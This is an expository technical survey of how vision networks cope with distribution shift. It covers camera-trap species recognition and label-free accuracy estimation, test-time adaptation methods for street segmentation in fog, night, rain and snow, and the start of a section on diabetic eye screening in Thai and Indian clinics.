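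Even the error at known locations understates the error in actual use. Beery and colleagues alternated training and test days because splitting the data at a single date introduced seasonal changes in vegetation and animals. A working camera always takes pictures in later weeks that the training data does not cover. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) focuses on this problem of recognition over time.

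Detecting animals transferred to new locations better than identifying their species did. Two detectors had an average precision of about 77 at known locations and 70 to 71 at new ones. The gap almost disappeared when each image sequence was scored by its most confident box, at 85 to 86 for known locations and 84 to 85 for new ones. Still, neither detector was ready to work without human review, because at a setting sensitive enough to find 95% of the animals, only about 1% of the boxes were correct.

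### iWildCam: 243 cameras to learn from

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets in which the test data come from different sources than the training data, such as other hospitals, countries or cameras. One of them, iWildCam, has 203,029 pictures from 323 camera traps and covers 182 species. It tests whether training on many more locations closes the gap.

iWildCam splits its pictures by camera. According to *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (2021), 243 cameras supply the training pictures, 32 others are for tuning, and another 48 are for the final test. A random split would put frames from the same sequence, or at least with the same background, in both the training and test sets, so a network could raise its score by remembering places. iWildCam also sets aside 8,154 test pictures from the 243 training cameras, so that testers can compare a network's performance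 at familiar and new locations.

Koh and colleagues score networks by macro F1, because conservationists care most about rare and endangered species, which barely affect overall accuracy. For each species, precision is the share of the pictures given that label that really show the species, and recall is the share of the species' pictures that get the label. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

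Macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over all species in the test. In a test of 1,000 pictures, with 900 of deer, 90 of coyotes and 10 of ocelots, a program that always answers "deer" is 90% accurate. Its F1 is 0.95 for deer and 0 for the other two species, so its macro F1 is 0.32, or 32 on the 0-to-100 scale that Koh and colleagues use.

The drawback is that ten ocelot pictures now count as much as 900 deer pictures, and two more mistakes on the ocelot pictures lower ocelot recall by 20 points. Miller and colleagues could not estimate the margin of error in the usual way, by repeatedly drawing random samples from the test set, because some samples would contain no pictures of the rarest species.

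An ordinary network scored 47.0 at known cameras and 31.0 at new ones. Koh and colleagues note that the gap could also arise if pictures from the new cameras were harder to classify. The best check would be to train on many pictures from the test cameras and see how much the score rises, but few projects have enough of them. For iWildCam, Koh and colleagues accept the simpler comparison between known and new cameras because they assigned the many cameras to training and testing at random, so neither group should be much harder. The two averages may still cover somewhat different sets of species.

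Training on 243 cameras therefore left a large gap. Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods that use the identity of each camera:

| Training method | Macro F1 at new cameras |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 31.0 |
| CORAL, which penalises differences between cameras in the mean and covariance of the network's features | 32.8 |
| Group DRO, which concentrates on the camera with the highest loss | 23.9 |
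| IRM, which penalises features that would need a different final layer for each camera | 15.1 |

Only CORAL helped, and by less than two points. Group DRO may do badly here because it gives the most weight to the camera with the highest loss, and that camera's pictures can be too dark or blurred for any network to learn from.

A well-built system could do better than these 2021 baselines. The baseline network classified whole pictures one at a time. The leading entries in the 2020 iWildCam competition, the source of Koh and colleagues' data, cropped the animals with a detector and used the image sequences.

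Most projects also have far fewer labelled training pictures than iWildCam's 129,809. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) trained networks on subsets of 1,370 to 25,931 pictures and tested them at the 32 tuning cameras. A network first trained with DINO, a method that learned from ImageNet's pictures without their labels, beat a CLIP network of the same type at both known and new cameras. Of the techniques they tried for making CLIP more robust, only averaging its weights from before and after fine-tuning helped significantly. CLIP's lead on ImageNet's shifted test sets is therefore a poor reason to choose it for a small camera-trap project.

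### Does a better ImageNet score help?

A project that can label pictures from its own cameras can fine-tune a network on them, so the network's accuracy without that training matters less. The project still has to choose which network to start from. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested whether ImageNet accuracy is a good basis for that choice. They fine-tuned 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on each of six datasets collected for practical purposes, and carefully tuned the training settings each time.

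Across all 19 networks, higher ImageNet accuracy generally went with better results, but the relationship nearly vanished among networks with accuracy above 70%. The table shows how many points a network gained on each task for each additional point of ImageNet accuracy, with all scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task | Gain per ImageNet point |
|---|---|
| Proteins in microscope pictures | 0.29 |
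| Animals in Beery and colleagues' camera traps | 0.11 |
| Melanoma in skin photographs | 0.05 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 0.02 |
| Eye disease in retinal photographs | 0.01 |
| Land use in satellite pictures | 0.00 |

For camera traps, ten more points on ImageNet would add roughly one point, and the trend is weak, with a correlation of 0.17. The satellite task left little room for improvement, since most networks scored above 99%. The retinal photographs left more room, because the winners of a public competition did considerably better than any of the 19 networks.

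Changing the training data sometimes helped when using a better network did not. One such change is augmentation, which randomly alters the training pictures to add variety. On the retinal photographs, stronger colour and shape changes alone raised the score by about 0.03, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the clinicians. Fine-tuning with RandAugment, a set of random edits, usually helped a ResNet-50 on both the retinal and the camera-trap pictures. It made no significant difference to two networks of a newer type, whose ImageNet training had already included such edits.

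Starting from CLIP also helped with camera traps, and the largest model reached 83.4%. This seems to conflict with Singh and colleagues' result, but Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt compared CLIP with networks that had mostly learned from ImageNet's labels, on a task with only 15 kinds of animal.

That 83.4% is only about 2 points higher than the 2018 Inception-v3 network's accuracy on whole pictures from known locations, though the two studies used slightly different versions of the data. Cropping to the animal raised the older network's accuracy by 11 points. A project with limited time would probably gain more from a good detector than from a newer classifier.

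All the camera-trap results in this study come from locations included in the networks' training data. They show how well each network learns to recognize animals against familiar backgrounds, but not which network would lose the least accuracy at a new site.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

When a project puts up a new camera, it has pictures from it within days but no labels. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a way to estimate a network's accuracy from such pictures, called average thresholded confidence. It needs a labelled test set from the source and has three steps:

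1. Measure the network's error rate on the source test set.
2. Find the threshold t for which the share of source pictures with confidence below t equals that error rate.
3. Count the share of target pictures with confidence below t, and take this as the error rate on the target.

If source accuracy is 80%, the method sets the confidence threshold so that 20% of the source pictures fall below it. If 35% of the pictures from the new camera fall below that threshold, the predicted accuracy there is 65%. Instead of the top confidence, the method can use entropy, which measures how widely the network spreads its probability over the classes.

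Garg and colleagues tested this on several kinds of shift. On natural shifts of ImageNet, such as ImageNetV2, the entropy version's estimates were off from the true accuracy by an average of 0.8 points. Averaging the network's confidences, another common method, gave an average error of 6.0 points. Both errors were measured after rescaling the confidences to match the network's accuracy on source data.

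The method doesn't assume that every picture below the threshold is wrong. It assumes that right answers below the threshold and wrong answers above it are equally common, so that they cancel out. The choice of t guarantees this on the source, but nothing guarantees it at a new site. These figures show how it can fail:

| | Known sites | New site |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold, wrong | 12% | 23% |
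| Below the threshold, right | 8% | 12% |
| Above the threshold, wrong | 8% | 24% |
| Above the threshold, right | 72% | 41% |
| Predicted accuracy | 80% | 65% |
| True accuracy | 80% | 53% |

At the new site, high-confidence mistakes are twice as common as low-confidence correct answers, and the estimate is 12 points too high. Beery and colleagues found high-confidence mistakes at their new locations. In one sequence, the network labeled a bobcat as a cat in all three frames, with an average confidence of 0.82. In another, it labeled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon, with a confidence of 0.84.

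Garg and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can work for every shift, because unlabelled pictures provide information only about P(x), while accuracy also depends on P(y | x). For example, a grey, blurred, dog-like shape might be a coyote nine times out of ten at the known sites and a fox otherwise. Suppose a new camera records many such shapes. The answer "coyote" is still right 90% of the time if coyotes and foxes are as common there as before, but it may be right only 40% of the time if the new site has mostly foxes. The pictures and the network's confidences are the same in both cases, so any estimate based only on them must be wrong in at least one.

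Accuracy estimates were also poor when the target contained new varieties of a class. Garg and colleagues trained networks on broad classes made up of some ImageNet categories and tested them on the same broad classes made up of different categories, as if a network had learned "dog" from spaniels and was then tested on terriers. The entropy version's estimates were off by 7 to 18 points on average, and the other methods did worse.

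They did not test the method on iWildCam, but *Agreement-on-the-Line* did and found an average error of 12.1 points. Plain average confidence was off by only 4.5 points, although it had done worse than the method on ImageNet's shifts.

An engineer can instead estimate accuracy by comparing networks with each other. The simplest version is to train two networks from different random starting points and use the share of the new camera's pictures on which they agree as the estimate. This fails when both networks have learned the same false association from the same backgrounds, because they then agree on their mistakes. On iWildCam, the estimate was off by 7.4 percentage points.

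The more elaborate form uses the line fitted to the agreement of many pairs of networks. On the probit scale,

estimated target accuracy = Φ(a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b)

where a and b are the slope and intercept of the agreement line. The published lines show how much depends on the dataset. For a network with 75% source accuracy, they give:

| | From the agreement line | From the accuracy line |
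|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 65% | 63% |
| iWildCam | 57% | 67% |

An engineer without labels would have only the middle column, which is 10 points too low on iWildCam. A refinement that also uses each network's agreement with the others reduced the average error on iWildCam to 5.0 points, about the same as the error from using average confidence.

Agreement does have one advantage over confidence. An engineer can check without any labels whether the agreement between pairs of models lies on a line, and if it doesn't, knows not to trust the estimate. On ImageNetV2 it lies almost exactly on a line, with an r² of 0.99, but on iWildCam the r² is only 0.42.

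Labelling a few hundred random pictures from iWildCam would still give a more accurate estimate than any of these methods. Methods that don't use labels are more useful for deciding which of many cameras a person should check first.

### What field projects use now

Current systems separate detecting animals, which transfers well to new places, from identifying their species, which doesn't. MegaDetector, which Microsoft developed from camera-trap pictures of many regions, finds animals of any species. Later versions also mark people and vehicles. *GreenCrossingAI* (2025) quotes MegaDetector's creator, Dan Morris, as saying that people mainly use it to discard blank pictures. This can save most of the sorting time at a windy site. But a discarded picture never reaches the classifier or the biologist, so a missed animal is harder to correct than a misidentified one.

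SpeciesNet then identifies the animal. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes the system as a combination of MegaDetector and a classifier with more than 2,000 labels. The system also has two safeguards for unfamiliar places.

Filtering predictions by country removes species that don't live where the camera is. This crudely corrects for label shift by setting the frequency of some classes to zero. It prevents the network from labeling an animal in Kenya as a puma, but can't help it tell a bobcat from a domestic cat when both live in the same valley.

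The other safeguard is to give a less specific answer, such as the genus or family, when the system is uncertain. If a classifier gives 45% to "coyote" and 40% to "grey wolf", naming either species carries a high risk of error. Both belong to the genus *Canis*, so the system can answer "*Canis*" with a combined probability of 85%, which is much more likely to be right. That answer may be too vague for a count of wolves, in which case somebody will have to look at the picture.

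*Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a paper on adapting animal-recognition models to British wildlife, cites an evaluation of camera-trap platforms on users' own pictures. The evaluation found low to moderate recall for individual species and concluded that most users would still need to review the predictions.

Published accuracies for new places can be much higher. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) cites earlier work that found accuracies of 81.8% for a model trained in the United States and tested on the same species in Canada, and 90% for a model tested on 23,868 pictures from 227 separate camera stations in Gabon. The Gabon result is good evidence that a model can work at unfamiliar stations, especially since the test included species missing from its training data. But both figures are overall accuracies, and a model can reach 90% by doing well on a few common species. The paper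 recommends interpreting any accuracy in light of how the researchers tested the model.

A project therefore needs to label pictures from its own cameras. A tester learns little more from 400 frames in 100 sequences than from 100 separate frames. The pictures should span several weeks and include both day and night. If some of them will also be used for fine-tuning, the tester should hold back whole sites to estimate how well the network will do at a new one.

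A random sample is a poor way to check the network's labels for rare species. If one animal picture in 500 shows an ocelot, a sample of 400 has a 45% chance of containing none. The biologist can instead check every picture that the network labels "ocelot", which measures precision. Ocelots that the network missed are harder to find, but pictures with a less specific label, such as "cat family", are a sensible place to start.

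The number of sites also limits how precisely a test can estimate a network's accuracy at new sites. Beery and colleagues tested at nine new sites. If accuracy varies between sites with a standard deviation of 15 points, an average over nine sites has a standard error of 5 points, however many pictures each camera took. A project with time to label 2,000 pictures will learn more about accuracy at its next site from 50 pictures at each of 40 cameras than from 500 at each of four.

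## From clear streets to night, fog, rain and snow: adapting a network while it runs

A camera trap stays in one place, so a biologist can label a few hundred of its pictures and fine-tune a network on them. But a car can drive from sunshine through a tunnel and into fog within minutes, too quickly for anyone to label new pictures. Test-time adaptation is meant to solve this problem by updating the network's parameters during use, based on the camera's unlabelled pictures.

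### Cityscapes and ACDC

The usual street-scene test starts with a network trained for semantic segmentation, which means labelling every pixel of a picture as road, person, sky and so on. Its source data come from *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016). Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues collected the pictures while driving through 50 cities, most of them German, from spring to autumn. They deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow, which they thought needed datasets of their own. Annotators labelled 5,000 of the pictures in fine detail, taking more than an hour and a half on each, and the test uses 19 of their classes.

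Light made a difference even in this fair weather. A network that Cordts and colleagues trained on 500 of the pictures scored 4.5 points higher on cool days than it did overall, and 0.9 points lower on warm days. They think the softer light of cloudy days explains the difference.

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) supply the target data in *ACDC*. They recorded Swiss roads in fog, at night, in rain and in snow, kept the stretches where the condition was intense, and chose about 1,000 pictures of each. They also drove every route again in clear daylight and used GPS to pair each picture with a clear view of the same place. Annotators first labelled what they could recognise in the picture itself, then used the clear view and the original video to label more. ACDC records which pixels' labels changed in the second round, which shows where the picture alone was unreadable.

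Both datasets score a network by intersection over union (IoU). For one class,

IoU = true positives / (true positives + false positives + false negatives)

where the counts are pixels over the whole test set. Suppose a network finds 80 of a pedestrian's 100 pixels and also labels 20 pixels of a lamp post as "person". Its IoU for that class is 80 / (80 + 20 + 20), or 67%. Mean IoU is the plain average over the 19 classes, so riders count as much as road, which covers far more of the picture.

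HRNet, one of the best segmentation networks of its time, had a mean IoU of 80.4% on Cityscapes. Sakaridis and colleagues tested it on ACDC, then trained it on ACDC's own labelled pictures and tested it again:

| HRNet's mean IoU | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Cityscapes | 38.4% | 20.6% | 44.8% | 35.1% |
| Drop from 80.4% | 42.0 points | 59.8 points | 35.6 points | 45.3 points |
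| Trained on ACDC | 74.7% | 65.3% | 77.7% | 76.3% |

At night, HRNet's IoU for sky was 0.1%, which means that either almost nothing it labelled as sky was sky, or it labelled almost none of the real sky correctly. A network of the same design recovered about 45 of the 60 lost points after training on labelled bad-weather pictures. Distribution shift therefore explains most of the drop, and information loss can explain at most the remaining 15 points or so.

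Weather may not account for all of that shift. ACDC has no labels for its fair-weather views, so the drops were measured between German streets and Swiss ones. Sakaridis and colleagues consider the two regions similar enough to ignore the difference, but the camera also changed, from an automotive camera to a GoPro. In a separate test, the network DeepLabv3+ scored 25.0% at night after training on Cityscapes and 40.7% after training only on ACDC's fog images. Daytime fog looks little like night, so some of this gain probably came from training on images from ACDC's camera and roads.

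### Fresh statistics

The simplest form of adaptation changes no trained weights. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel, a map of how strongly some feature appears across the picture. If x is a value in the channel, μ the channel's mean and σ its standard deviation, the layer computes

x̄ = (x − μ) / σ

output = γ × x̄ + β

The scale γ and shift β are trained parameters. In ordinary use, μ and σ are fixed numbers from the training data.

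Suppose a channel that responds to edges has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in clear weather. A kerb with a value of 18 becomes (18 − 10)/4 = 2, a strong signal. If fog halves all the values, the same kerb gives 9, which becomes (9 − 10)/4 = −0.25 with the old statistics. If the layer instead computes the mean and standard deviation from the foggy pictures, which are 5 and 2, the kerb becomes (9 − 5)/2 = 2 again.

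Fresh statistics can help a great deal. In *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023), they raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.0% to 31.5% on the most severe level of damage in ImageNet-C, a set of images damaged by software.

### TENT: making the network more certain

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, added a training step that needs no labels. Their method, usually written TENT, lowers the entropy, or spread, of the network's predictions:

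H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each class and the sum runs over all classes. For each batch of pictures, TENT:

1. recomputes μ and σ in every normalisation layer;
2. makes its predictions;
3. works out how small changes to γ and β would lower the average entropy, and makes those changes for the next batch.

All other weights stay fixed. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the parameters, which keeps the method quick and limits how far the network can drift.

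If a picture has two possible answers and an update moves their probabilities from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.8, 0.2), the entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.50 whether the favoured answer is right or wrong. Minimising entropy works only because confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones, so features that make the network more certain tend to be useful.

TENT had an error rate of 44.0% on ImageNet-C, averaged over all levels of damage, compared with 49.9% for fresh statistics alone and 47.4% for the best special training the paper cites. It failed when the network's initial predictions were mostly wrong. A network trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of photographed house numbers, and TENT raised the error rate to 79.8%.

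Entropy is also a flawed goal because a network that labels every pixel "road" with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, the best possible score. Sharing γ and β across a batch makes this outcome harder to reach, because the same change has to suit many pictures, but the formula doesn't rule it out.

### Small and one-sided batches

Both methods depend on which pictures are in the batch. A channel's estimated mean is typically off by an eighth of a standard deviation with 64 independent pictures, and by half a standard deviation with four.

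A larger batch doesn't help if all its pictures show the same thing. Suppose a channel responds to lorries, with a usual mean of 2 and standard deviation of 2, and a lorry gives it a value of 6. Normalizing with the old statistics turns this into a strong signal of 2. If the car waits behind a lorry and every frame in the batch has a value near 6, the new mean is also about 6, and subtracting it removes the lorry's signal.

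Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues avoided this problem in TENT's tests by shuffling the images, but a car receives frames in the order its camera records them. ACDC's camera records 30 frames a second, so 64 consecutive frames cover about two seconds of driving.

Later methods choose which pictures to learn from. One of them, EATA, skips pictures with high entropy and pictures that resemble earlier ones (*A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, 2023). It skips high-entropy pictures because the EATA team found that learning from them can reduce accuracy (*Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, 2024). The entropy filter still lets through pictures that the network misclassifies with high confidence.

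### CoTTA: conditions that keep changing

Early tests of adaptation reset the network for each new kind of damage. In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) let it keep adapting without a reset, as it would have to in a car. On CIFAR100-C, a set of small damaged pictures, TENT did well at first, but its error rate then rose sharply. By the fifteenth and last kind of damage, it was 90.4%, compared with 41.2% for the same network without adaptation.

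Their own method, CoTTA, keeps two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, which start out identical. For each incoming picture:

1. The teacher predicts the labels. If the original network has low confidence on the picture, the teacher labels several altered copies and CoTTA averages the results. For street scenes, it uses seven sizes and their mirror images.
2. CoTTA adjusts all the student's weights so that its predictions move towards the teacher's.
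3. It moves the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's: new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × student.
4. It picks a small share of the student's weights at random and sets them back to their original values.

The teacher's prediction is the final answer. With α = 0.999, the usual setting, one bad update to the student moves the teacher's weights only a thousandth of the way toward the student's. Random restoration counters slow drift. If each weight has a 1% chance of being restored at every step, only 37% of the weights go 100 steps without being restored.

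On CIFAR10-C, a similar set with ten classes, TENT's error rate was 20.7%. The averaged teacher reduced it to 18.3%, adding the altered copies reduced it to 17.4%, and adding the restoration reduced it to 16.2%.

Wang, Fink and colleagues then tested adaptation from Cityscapes to ACDC with SegFormer-B5, a transformer network. They gave it 400 images each of fog, night, rain and snow, and repeated the sequence ten times.

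| Mean IoU | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 69.1% | 40.3% | 59.7% | 57.8% | 56.7% |
| Fresh statistics | 62.3% | 38.0% | 54.6% | 53.0% | 52.0% |
| TENT, first round | 69.0% | 40.2% | 60.1% | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| TENT, tenth round | 61.8% | 29.8% | 51.9% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| CoTTA, first round | 70.9% | 41.2% | 62.4% | 59.7% | 58.6% |
| CoTTA, tenth round | 70.8% | 41.0% | 62.8% | 59.7% | 58.6% |

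CoTTA stayed stable, but it scored only 1.9 points higher than the same network without adaptation, and less than one point higher at night, when the network performed worst. The choice of network made a much larger difference. SegFormer without adaptation scored about twice as high at night as HRNet had, although the two studies used different ACDC pictures.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the simpler methods because SegFormer has only one batch normalisation layer. Its other normalisation layers work on each picture separately and have no stored statistics to replace. The batch also contained only one picture.

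The ten rounds are also a weak test of stability, because they repeat the same 1,600 images and total only 16,000 updates. A car that updated on every frame from a 30-frame-per-second camera would make that many in about nine minutes.

### Longer runs and a simple reset

Press and colleagues built a test called Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), in which each run has 7.5 million pictures from ImageNet's validation set, ten times as many as the usual test. Software applies two kinds of damage to each picture and slowly strengthens one while weakening the other, as when fog turns to rain. It keeps the difficulty constant, so that a fall in accuracy reflects a change in the network and not harder pictures. Press and colleagues call a network "collapsed" once its accuracy is below that of the same network without adaptation.

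They also proposed RDumb, a deliberately crude method that lowers entropy with EATA's filters and resets all the parameters to their original values every 1,000 steps. The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy.

| | Usual test | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Fresh statistics | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| TENT | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
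| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

CoTTA nearly doubled the network's accuracy on the usual test but cut it by more than half on the two easier levels of the longer test. When the statistics were recomputed for each batch, accuracy did not collapse at any level, because each batch's statistics replace the previous ones and errors don't accumulate.

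Resetting works because adaptation is fast. In tests without resets, the underlying method reached its best accuracy after about 200 steps, then declined more slowly than it had risen. A reset therefore causes a short period of poor answers but prevents a long decline. The interval hardly matters, since accuracy on a separate tuning set was 46.7% with resets every 1,000 steps and 46.4% with resets every 2,000.

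EATA, which uses a penalty to keep important weights near their original values, came close to RDumb with a ResNet-50. With a vision transformer, it collapsed on the medium level, scoring 38.5%, compared with 42.0% without adaptation and 50.2% with RDumb. Resetting doesn't always help either, since a Swin transformer on the hard level scored 8.0% with RDumb and 9.3% without adaptation.

These results show that ten stable rounds on ACDC are poor evidence that CoTTA would stay stable on a long drive through real rain. They don't prove that it would collapse, because they all come from classifying images with artificial damage.

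### Replies to RDumb

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, trace the collapse to CoTTA's moving teacher. After n steps with averaging factor α, the teacher's weights are

αⁿ × original weights + (1 − α) × Σ αⁿ⁻ⁱ × student's weights at step i

where i runs from 1 to n. With α = 0.999, the original weights' direct share is 37% after 1,000 steps and under 1% after 5,000. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of past students, including their errors, and it passes those errors on to the next student. Slower averaging only delays the problem. CoTTA with α = 0.9999 did better than a fixed teacher over 20 repeats of ImageNet-C, but much worse over 100.

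Their remedy is to set α to 1, so that the teacher's weights never change, and to take the final answer from the student. They tested this with the training objectives of CoTTA and AdaContrast, another teacher-student method, stripped of all other safeguards:

| Objective and teacher | ImageNet-C once | ImageNet-C 20 times | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| CoTTA's, moving teacher | 27.3% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
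| CoTTA's, fixed teacher | 28.8% | 31.3% | 27.2% |
| AdaContrast's, moving teacher | 35.5% | 22.1% | 5.8% |
| AdaContrast's, fixed teacher | 35.4% | 36.9% | 31.8% |

A fixed teacher clearly prevents the collapse, but how much the student adds is less clear. Across the three levels of CCC, Press and colleagues' figures average 25.8% for fresh statistics alone and 32.6% for RDumb. The networks without adaptation differ by less than a point between the two studies, so their results can be roughly compared. The comparison suggests that CoTTA's objective with a fixed teacher gains little over fresh statistics, which the fixed teacher also uses, and that AdaContrast's objective performs about as well as RDumb.

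Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, keep the resets but object to the timetable. Weather doesn't change every 1,000 steps, and a full reset throws away whatever the network has usefully learned. They reset when the predictions crowd into a few classes. To detect this, they average the network's raw scores over a batch, turn the result into probabilities p, and calculate

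C = Σ p log p

This is entropy without the minus sign, so it rises towards zero as one class comes to dominate. C is −1.39 when four classes are equally common, and −0.17 when one class makes up 97% and the other three 1% each. When C exceeds its running average, the method resets the layers nearest the output, and it resets more layers the further C is above the average.

Lim and colleagues report a 44% improvement over the best earlier method on CCC's hard level. RDumb's accuracy there was 9.6% with a ResNet-50, so a large relative gain may amount to a few percentage points.

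### Recent results on ACDC

Newer methods have improved slowly on CoTTA in street scenes, raising the gain over no adaptation from about 2 points to about 5.5 in four years. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, lists 62.2% as the best result from Cityscapes to ACDC, achieved by Hybrid-TTA, which is also about 20 times faster than comparable methods. *Dance Across Shifts* (2026) uses a small number of computer-generated street scenes to guide the adaptation and reports 61.7%, 61.8% and 62.1% over three rounds.

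Differences of a point or two between papers mean little. The survey reports 59.3% for CoTTA and 55.3% for fresh statistics, while Wang, Fink and colleagues had measured 58.6% and 52.0% with the same type of network. Both sources report 56.7% without adaptation, as does *Instance-Aware Test-Time Segmentation for Continual Domain Shifts* (2025).

A larger improvement has come from better encoders, the part of a network that turns a picture into features. *FisherTune* (2025) compares ways of fine-tuning DINOv2, the encoder trained without labels, on Cityscapes. One method, which trains only 3 million parameters, reached 72.0% on ACDC without adapting during use, almost 10 points above Hybrid-TTA. The network is different and the test settings may be too, so the figures don't isolate the encoder's effect. DINOv2's training pictures may also have included plenty of fog and snow.

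A strong encoder doesn't guarantee a good result. *U-SEG* (2026) reports that DINOv2 trained on Cityscapes lagged behind an ordinary ResNet-50 on that dataset, whatever the researchers tried. A small DINOv2 easily beat the ResNet-50 on ADE20K, which has more varied scenes, so they attribute the problem to the lack of variety in Cityscapes. Freezing parts of the encoder did not solve it, although *DINOv3* (2025) matches the best published result on ADE20K with the encoder completely frozen and only the final part trained, partly on other varied datasets.

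### Training on bad-weather pictures

The alternative is to collect bad-weather pictures beforehand. Sakaridis and colleagues compared several ways of using them with DeepLabv2, an older network:

| Training | Mean IoU on ACDC |
|---|---|
| Cityscapes only | 38.0% |
| Cityscapes and unlabelled ACDC pictures, best of eight methods | 45.7% |
| 100 labelled ACDC pictures | 47.1% |
| 200 labelled ACDC pictures | 49.3% |
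| 1,600 labelled ACDC pictures | 55.3% |

Six of the eight methods that used unlabelled pictures did worse than training on Cityscapes alone. They had all done well at adapting from computer-game scenes to real streets, so success on one kind of shift was a poor predictor of success on another.

One ACDC picture takes 3.3 hours to label, so 100 take about 330 hours, or two months of one person's work. A carmaker can easily afford that. Training on these labels also need not make the network worse in clear weather. HRNet trained on Cityscapes and ACDC together scored 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC, about as good as or better than separate networks trained on each dataset.

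However, the conditions covered in training still matter. DeepLabv3+ trained on ACDC's rain images scored 63.5% on snow but 46.0% on night images, compared with 59.2% for the version trained on night images. Fog, rain and snow images can partly substitute for one another in training, but none of them can replace night images.

Software can add fog to labelled fair-weather pictures with little work, since the labels stay the same. Training on these pictures has had mixed results on real fog. A network trained on an artificially foggy version of Cityscapes scored 45.6% on ACDC's fog, slightly below the 46.4% of RefineNet, which was trained on the clear version. Another network, trained on improved artificial fog and real foggy pictures from Zurich, scored 51.2%. The evidence is weak because the training methods also differed, but it gives no reason to rely on simulated fog alone.

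### Approving a network that keeps changing

A safety test normally covers one fixed set of parameters. With test-time adaptation, each car has its own parameters within minutes, depending on where it has driven. A safety engineer therefore has to ask how far the test result still applies to the adapted network.

The length of the test is the first thing to check. CoTTA passed the usual ImageNet-C test but failed one ten times longer, so a good result is evidence for only about as many updates as the test contained. Compulsory resets make the problem manageable, because an engineer can test many complete stretches between resets. RDumb resets the network every 1,000 steps of 64 pictures, which is about 36 minutes at 30 frames a second. The tests should include the worst sequences, such as half an hour in the dark followed by low sun.

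The engineer should also ask for results by class. If adaptation raises the IoU of 18 classes by 3 points each but lowers the IoU of "person" by 20, mean IoU still rises by nearly 2 points.

Failures on the road are hard to notice because there are no labels to check predictions against. Confidence is an unreliable warning sign for a method that raises confidence by design. Even without adaptation, it is a poor guide to which parts of an image are unreadable. ACDC has a score that rewards low confidence on the pixels annotators couldn't identify and high confidence elsewhere. On this score, DeepLabv3+ got 67.8% with its own confidence and 70.0% when Sakaridis and colleagues treated every pixel as certain. The size of the weights is no better as a warning sign, because Press and colleagues found that it grows sharply only after accuracy has collapsed.

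Lim and colleagues' measure of crowded predictions is more promising. In one experiment on CCC's hard level, its correlation with accuracy had a magnitude of 0.88. But an empty motorway at night also contains few classes and might set off a false alarm, so the measure would need testing on real drives. A frozen copy of the approved network could also run alongside the adapting one as a second check and take over when needed. However, adaptation is supposed to change some answers, so disagreement between the two doesn't show which is right.

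The car's computer must also do all this in time. *CRoP* (2024), a paper on recognising people's activities from sensor data, warns that methods like CoTTA add computation and can cause delays that make them unsuitable for urgent decisions. For one frame, CoTTA can make 14 extra predictions on altered copies alone.

Finally, investigators need to be able to reconstruct the network after a crash. Two cars with the same software version may label the same frame differently, so each car would have to save its current parameters, or every picture since the last reset along with CoTTA's random choices. A manufacturer can avoid this by using the cars' pictures to train a new version at the factory, testing it, and sending the same fixed parameters to every car.

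## Eye screening in Thai and Indian clinics

Medical software can reject a poor image, whereas the network in a moving car has to label every frame. If a photograph of a patient's eye is too dark or blurred, Google's screening system for diabetic eye disease can withhold a diagnosis, and a nurse can retake the photograph or send the patient to a specialist. Researchers have studied the system in ordinary clinics in Thailand and India.

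### The disease and the camera

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensing layer at the back of the eye. The vessels leak or close up, and many patients notice nothing until their sight is at risk. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, go blind within five years. Laser treatment and injections make blindness much less likely.

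A fundus camera shines light through the pupil to photograph the retina, so the pupil limits the light as a lens opening does. If a bright room shrinks the pupil from 6 to 3 millimetres across, its area falls to a quarter and the image becomes much darker. Drops can widen the pupil, but they blur the patient's sight for hours, so many screening programmes first try to take the photograph without them, ideally in a dark room.

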